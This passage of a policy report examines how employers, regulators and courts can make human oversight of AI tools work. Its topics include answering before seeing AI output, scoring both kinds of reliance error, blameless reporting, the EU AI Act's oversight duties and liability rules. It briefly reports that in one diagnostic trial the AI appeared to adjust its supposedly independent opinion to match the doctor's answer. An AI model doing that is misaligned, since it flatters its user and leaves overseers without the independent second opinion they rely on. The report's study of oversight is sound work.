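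Explanations again had a drawback, as fewer participants opened all the evidence with an explanation (about 56 per cent) than without one (83 per cent). Explanations also did not change how well people told right verdicts from wrong ones. An employer choosing a tool might therefore do better to ask for the exact passage behind each answer than for a fuller explanation.

### Having the worker judge first

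Workers who record their own answer before seeing the AI's have something to compare it with. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the order matters for diagnosis. The study gave 70 US doctors difficult cases based on real patients. Some doctors used an AI from the start. Others first answered without it, then received an AI analysis that compared their opinion with the AI's.

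Doctors scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they answered first, a difference that could be due to chance. Without AI, they scored 75 per cent. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher than those who answered first. Among those who answered first, scores on this part rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

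The AI in this trial scored about as well alone as the doctors did with it, so there was little over-reliance to prevent. Having the worker answer first may matter more with a weaker tool. The AI also seemed to adapt its supposedly independent opinion to the doctor's answer. An employer that wants two separate opinions should not show the AI the worker's answer until the AI has given its own.

Answering first may still protect a doctor legally, as the experiment on double reading suggests, even if it adds little accuracy. A stricter method makes people say why the AI might be wrong before they accept its answer. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), earlier research found that this reduces over-reliance, but people often find the most effective methods frustrating or cumbersome. A busy worker may soon type the same reason every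 time.

### Scoring both kinds of error

Recording a first answer also makes it possible to assess workers fairly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures for cases where the worker and the AI initially disagree. One is how often a worker who was wrong switches to the AI's right answer. The other is how often a worker who was right keeps that answer when the AI is wrong.

Suppose an employer reviews 50 disagreements in which the AI was right 40 times and the worker 10 times.

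| Worker | Switched when the AI was right | Kept own answer when the AI was wrong | Right final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always switches | 40 of 40 | 0 of 10 | 40 |
| Never switches | 0 of 40 | 10 of 10 | 10 |
| Switches selectively | 36 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 43 |

An employer who tracked only how often workers accept wrong AI advice, or only how often they reject correct advice, would give a perfect score to someone who always rejected the advice or always accepted it. Scoring both gives workers a reason to tell good advice from bad. If one error does more harm, the employer can give it more weight.

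The measures depend on knowing the right answer, which may take months to establish reliably. They also exclude cases in which the worker and the AI agreed from the start, since these do not show whether the worker relied on the AI. With only ten cases in the third column, a single decision changes the score by 10 percentage points. The scores are better for training or comparing teams than for disciplining an individual. Until there are enough cases, an employer can use process accountability.

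Employers can assess a tool in the same way. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports a test of an AI that helps people review default judgments, which are rulings against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Reviewers followed some wrong recommendations on points that people without the AI got right, but they caught most of the AI's mistakes. They gained more from its correct recommendations than they lost from the wrong ones. An employer who counted only the over-reliance might have rejected a useful tool.

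### Reporting errors without blame

Aviation has a well-established way to learn from mistakes that people would rather hide. US pilots, air traffic controllers and others can send confidential reports to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. NASA removes the names before it shares the information. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can usually avoid a fine or a suspended licence. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

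A hospital or law firm could invite similar reports about AI. A doctor might report nearly accepting a wrong recommendation, or overriding one that turned out to be right. Colleagues would learn where the tool fails, which few of them can discover from their own cases. Staff who hide their use of AI might also be more willing to mention it.

In the cost model, this reduces the blame workers face for errors they report. If it protected workers from blame for every error, they would also have less reason to check. An employer can limit this effect by excluding workers who knowingly skipped a required check, as the aviation system excludes deliberate violations.

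The argument for using this system with AI rests mainly on the comparison with aviation. Voluntary reports show what kinds of errors occur but not how often, because nobody knows how many go unreported. The system also excludes accidents. If a hospital copied it, a doctor could safely report a near miss but would still face blame once a patient had come to harm, which is when the conflict is most serious.

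### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of these working conditions. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and medical devices. Article 14, as reproduced by activeMind.legal, requires these systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output, override it, stop the system and "remain aware" of automation bias.

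The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". They must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

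Under these duties, a bank that uses AI to assess people's credit would need someone with authority to oversee it. That person need not be the loan officer who meets the customer, so the officer could still have to explain a decision that only a colleague can change.

The articles are weaker on time and blame. In Article 26, "support" could reasonably include enough hours to check the output, but the article also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources. Article 14 mentions over-reliance but not under-reliance. Neither article expressly protects a worker from discipline for overriding the system, and either side could use the logs in a dispute about it.

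An organisation may also comply only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that teams often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but not whether that person has been trained or can stop the system.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in areas such as employment and credit, according to the National Law Review. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment did not change the requirement for competence, training and authority, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows. Many everyday uses, such as asking a chatbot to draft a market report, would normally fall outside the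 high-risk rules.

### Protecting workers who override AI

California's legislature passed a bill, AB 2575, that would have protected clinicians who override software that advises on care. The bill also addressed responsibility when clinicians do not override it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), two other bills that Newsom signed, AB 1979 and SB 503, leave professional judgement with the clinician. California's clinicians therefore keep the responsibility for disagreeing with an algorithm but lack the protection AB 2575 would have given them.

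Unions can seek protection through contracts. Nurses at Allegheny General Hospital won AI safeguards in a new contract, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026). For workers who override AI, a limit on discipline, with a way to challenge the employer's decision, would help more than a promise to consult staff about new tools.

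A right to override is also of little use if nobody on duty can exercise it. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes Susan, a fictional nurse based on real nurses' experiences. She spends a week looking for someone who can override the AI scheduling system, finds nobody, and works a shift she had asked not to work.

Protecting workers who override advice can also lead them to reject good advice. If workers faced equal blame for following wrong advice and for overriding right advice, a law that halved the blame for overriding would lower the threshold for an override, under the formula in the cost model, from a 50 per cent chance that the advice is wrong to a 33 per cent chance. Workers who had been afraid to reject bad advice would reject more of it, but others would reject more good advice. Most of the bail judges described earlier made worse decisions when they overrode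 the algorithm. A law could reduce this risk by protecting only overrides for which the worker recorded a reason based on the case.

### Safe harbours and shared liability

In *Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care*, Aiersilan (2026) proposes "safe harbour" protocols for hospitals, which would protect clinicians from liability when they override a flawed AI recommendation after assessing it critically. The proposal would also require hospitals to audit AI systems before using them, and would treat the doctor and the AI as a single unit responsible for the diagnosis.

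Legal protection for doctors who override flawed AI recommendations would not cover the case that worries doctors most, which is rejecting advice that seemed wrong but turned out to be right. A doctor who rejects bad advice has usually helped the patient and so has less need of protection. A hospital's protocol cannot normally stop a patient from suing, so a full safe harbour would require a change in the law. If the doctor and the AI are jointly responsible, someone still has to pay the AI's share of any damages.

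A safe harbour could instead protect anyone who did an agreed check, whichever way they then decided. If it cut the blame for both errors by the same proportion, the threshold for overriding would stay the same and the rule would favour neither error. Workers would also have a strong reason to check, since they would lose the protection if they didn't. The main danger is that staff would complete the procedure without thinking. Injured patients would also need another source of compensation, such as the hospital or its insurer.

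If employers, who set the schedule and choose the tool, had to pay for errors, they would have a reason to pay for more checking. The conflict would remain, however, if they responded by disciplining whoever signed the work.

Developers are better placed than users to fix faults that no user can see. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must adopt by 9 December 2026, lets people injured by defective software claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, though they must still show that the product was defective and caused the harm. But developer liability may lead users to check less if, as in the earlier example, it relieves them of part of the blame.

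### Whether oversight rules legitimise faulty systems

Ben Green, a technology policy scholar at the University of Michigan, objects to relying on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Green also argued that the policies make matters worse, because a government can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. That person can then take the blame for a failure that began with the decision to use the system.

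Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm for a given decision and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. This would move the burden of proof to the agency from the worker, who would otherwise have to catch the algorithm's errors.

Much of the evidence on checking supports Green's first claim. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, also questions the assumption that clinicians will review AI output effectively and consistently. But the intensive care doctors in Festor and colleagues' simulation and the reviewers of default judgments both caught most of the AI's mistakes. Even an unreliable overseer may stop a disaster or give a customer someone to appeal to, so removing that person because they miss some errors could leave the public worse off.

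This is a good reason to keep human overseers, but it does not answer Green's demand for evidence that they can do the job. Before introducing a tool, an employer could test whether staff can do it by adding known errors to realistic work and measuring how many they catch in the time they would normally have. The employer should also count how many correct outputs they reject. Article 26 does not expressly require such a test.

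The testing and public review that Green proposes take time, and delaying a tool that works better than current practice is a form of under-adoption. Public approval makes more sense for a bail algorithm than for a law firm's drafting software. A private employer could still adopt Green's central idea and use the test results to decide whether the worker is the right person to answer for the tool's errors.
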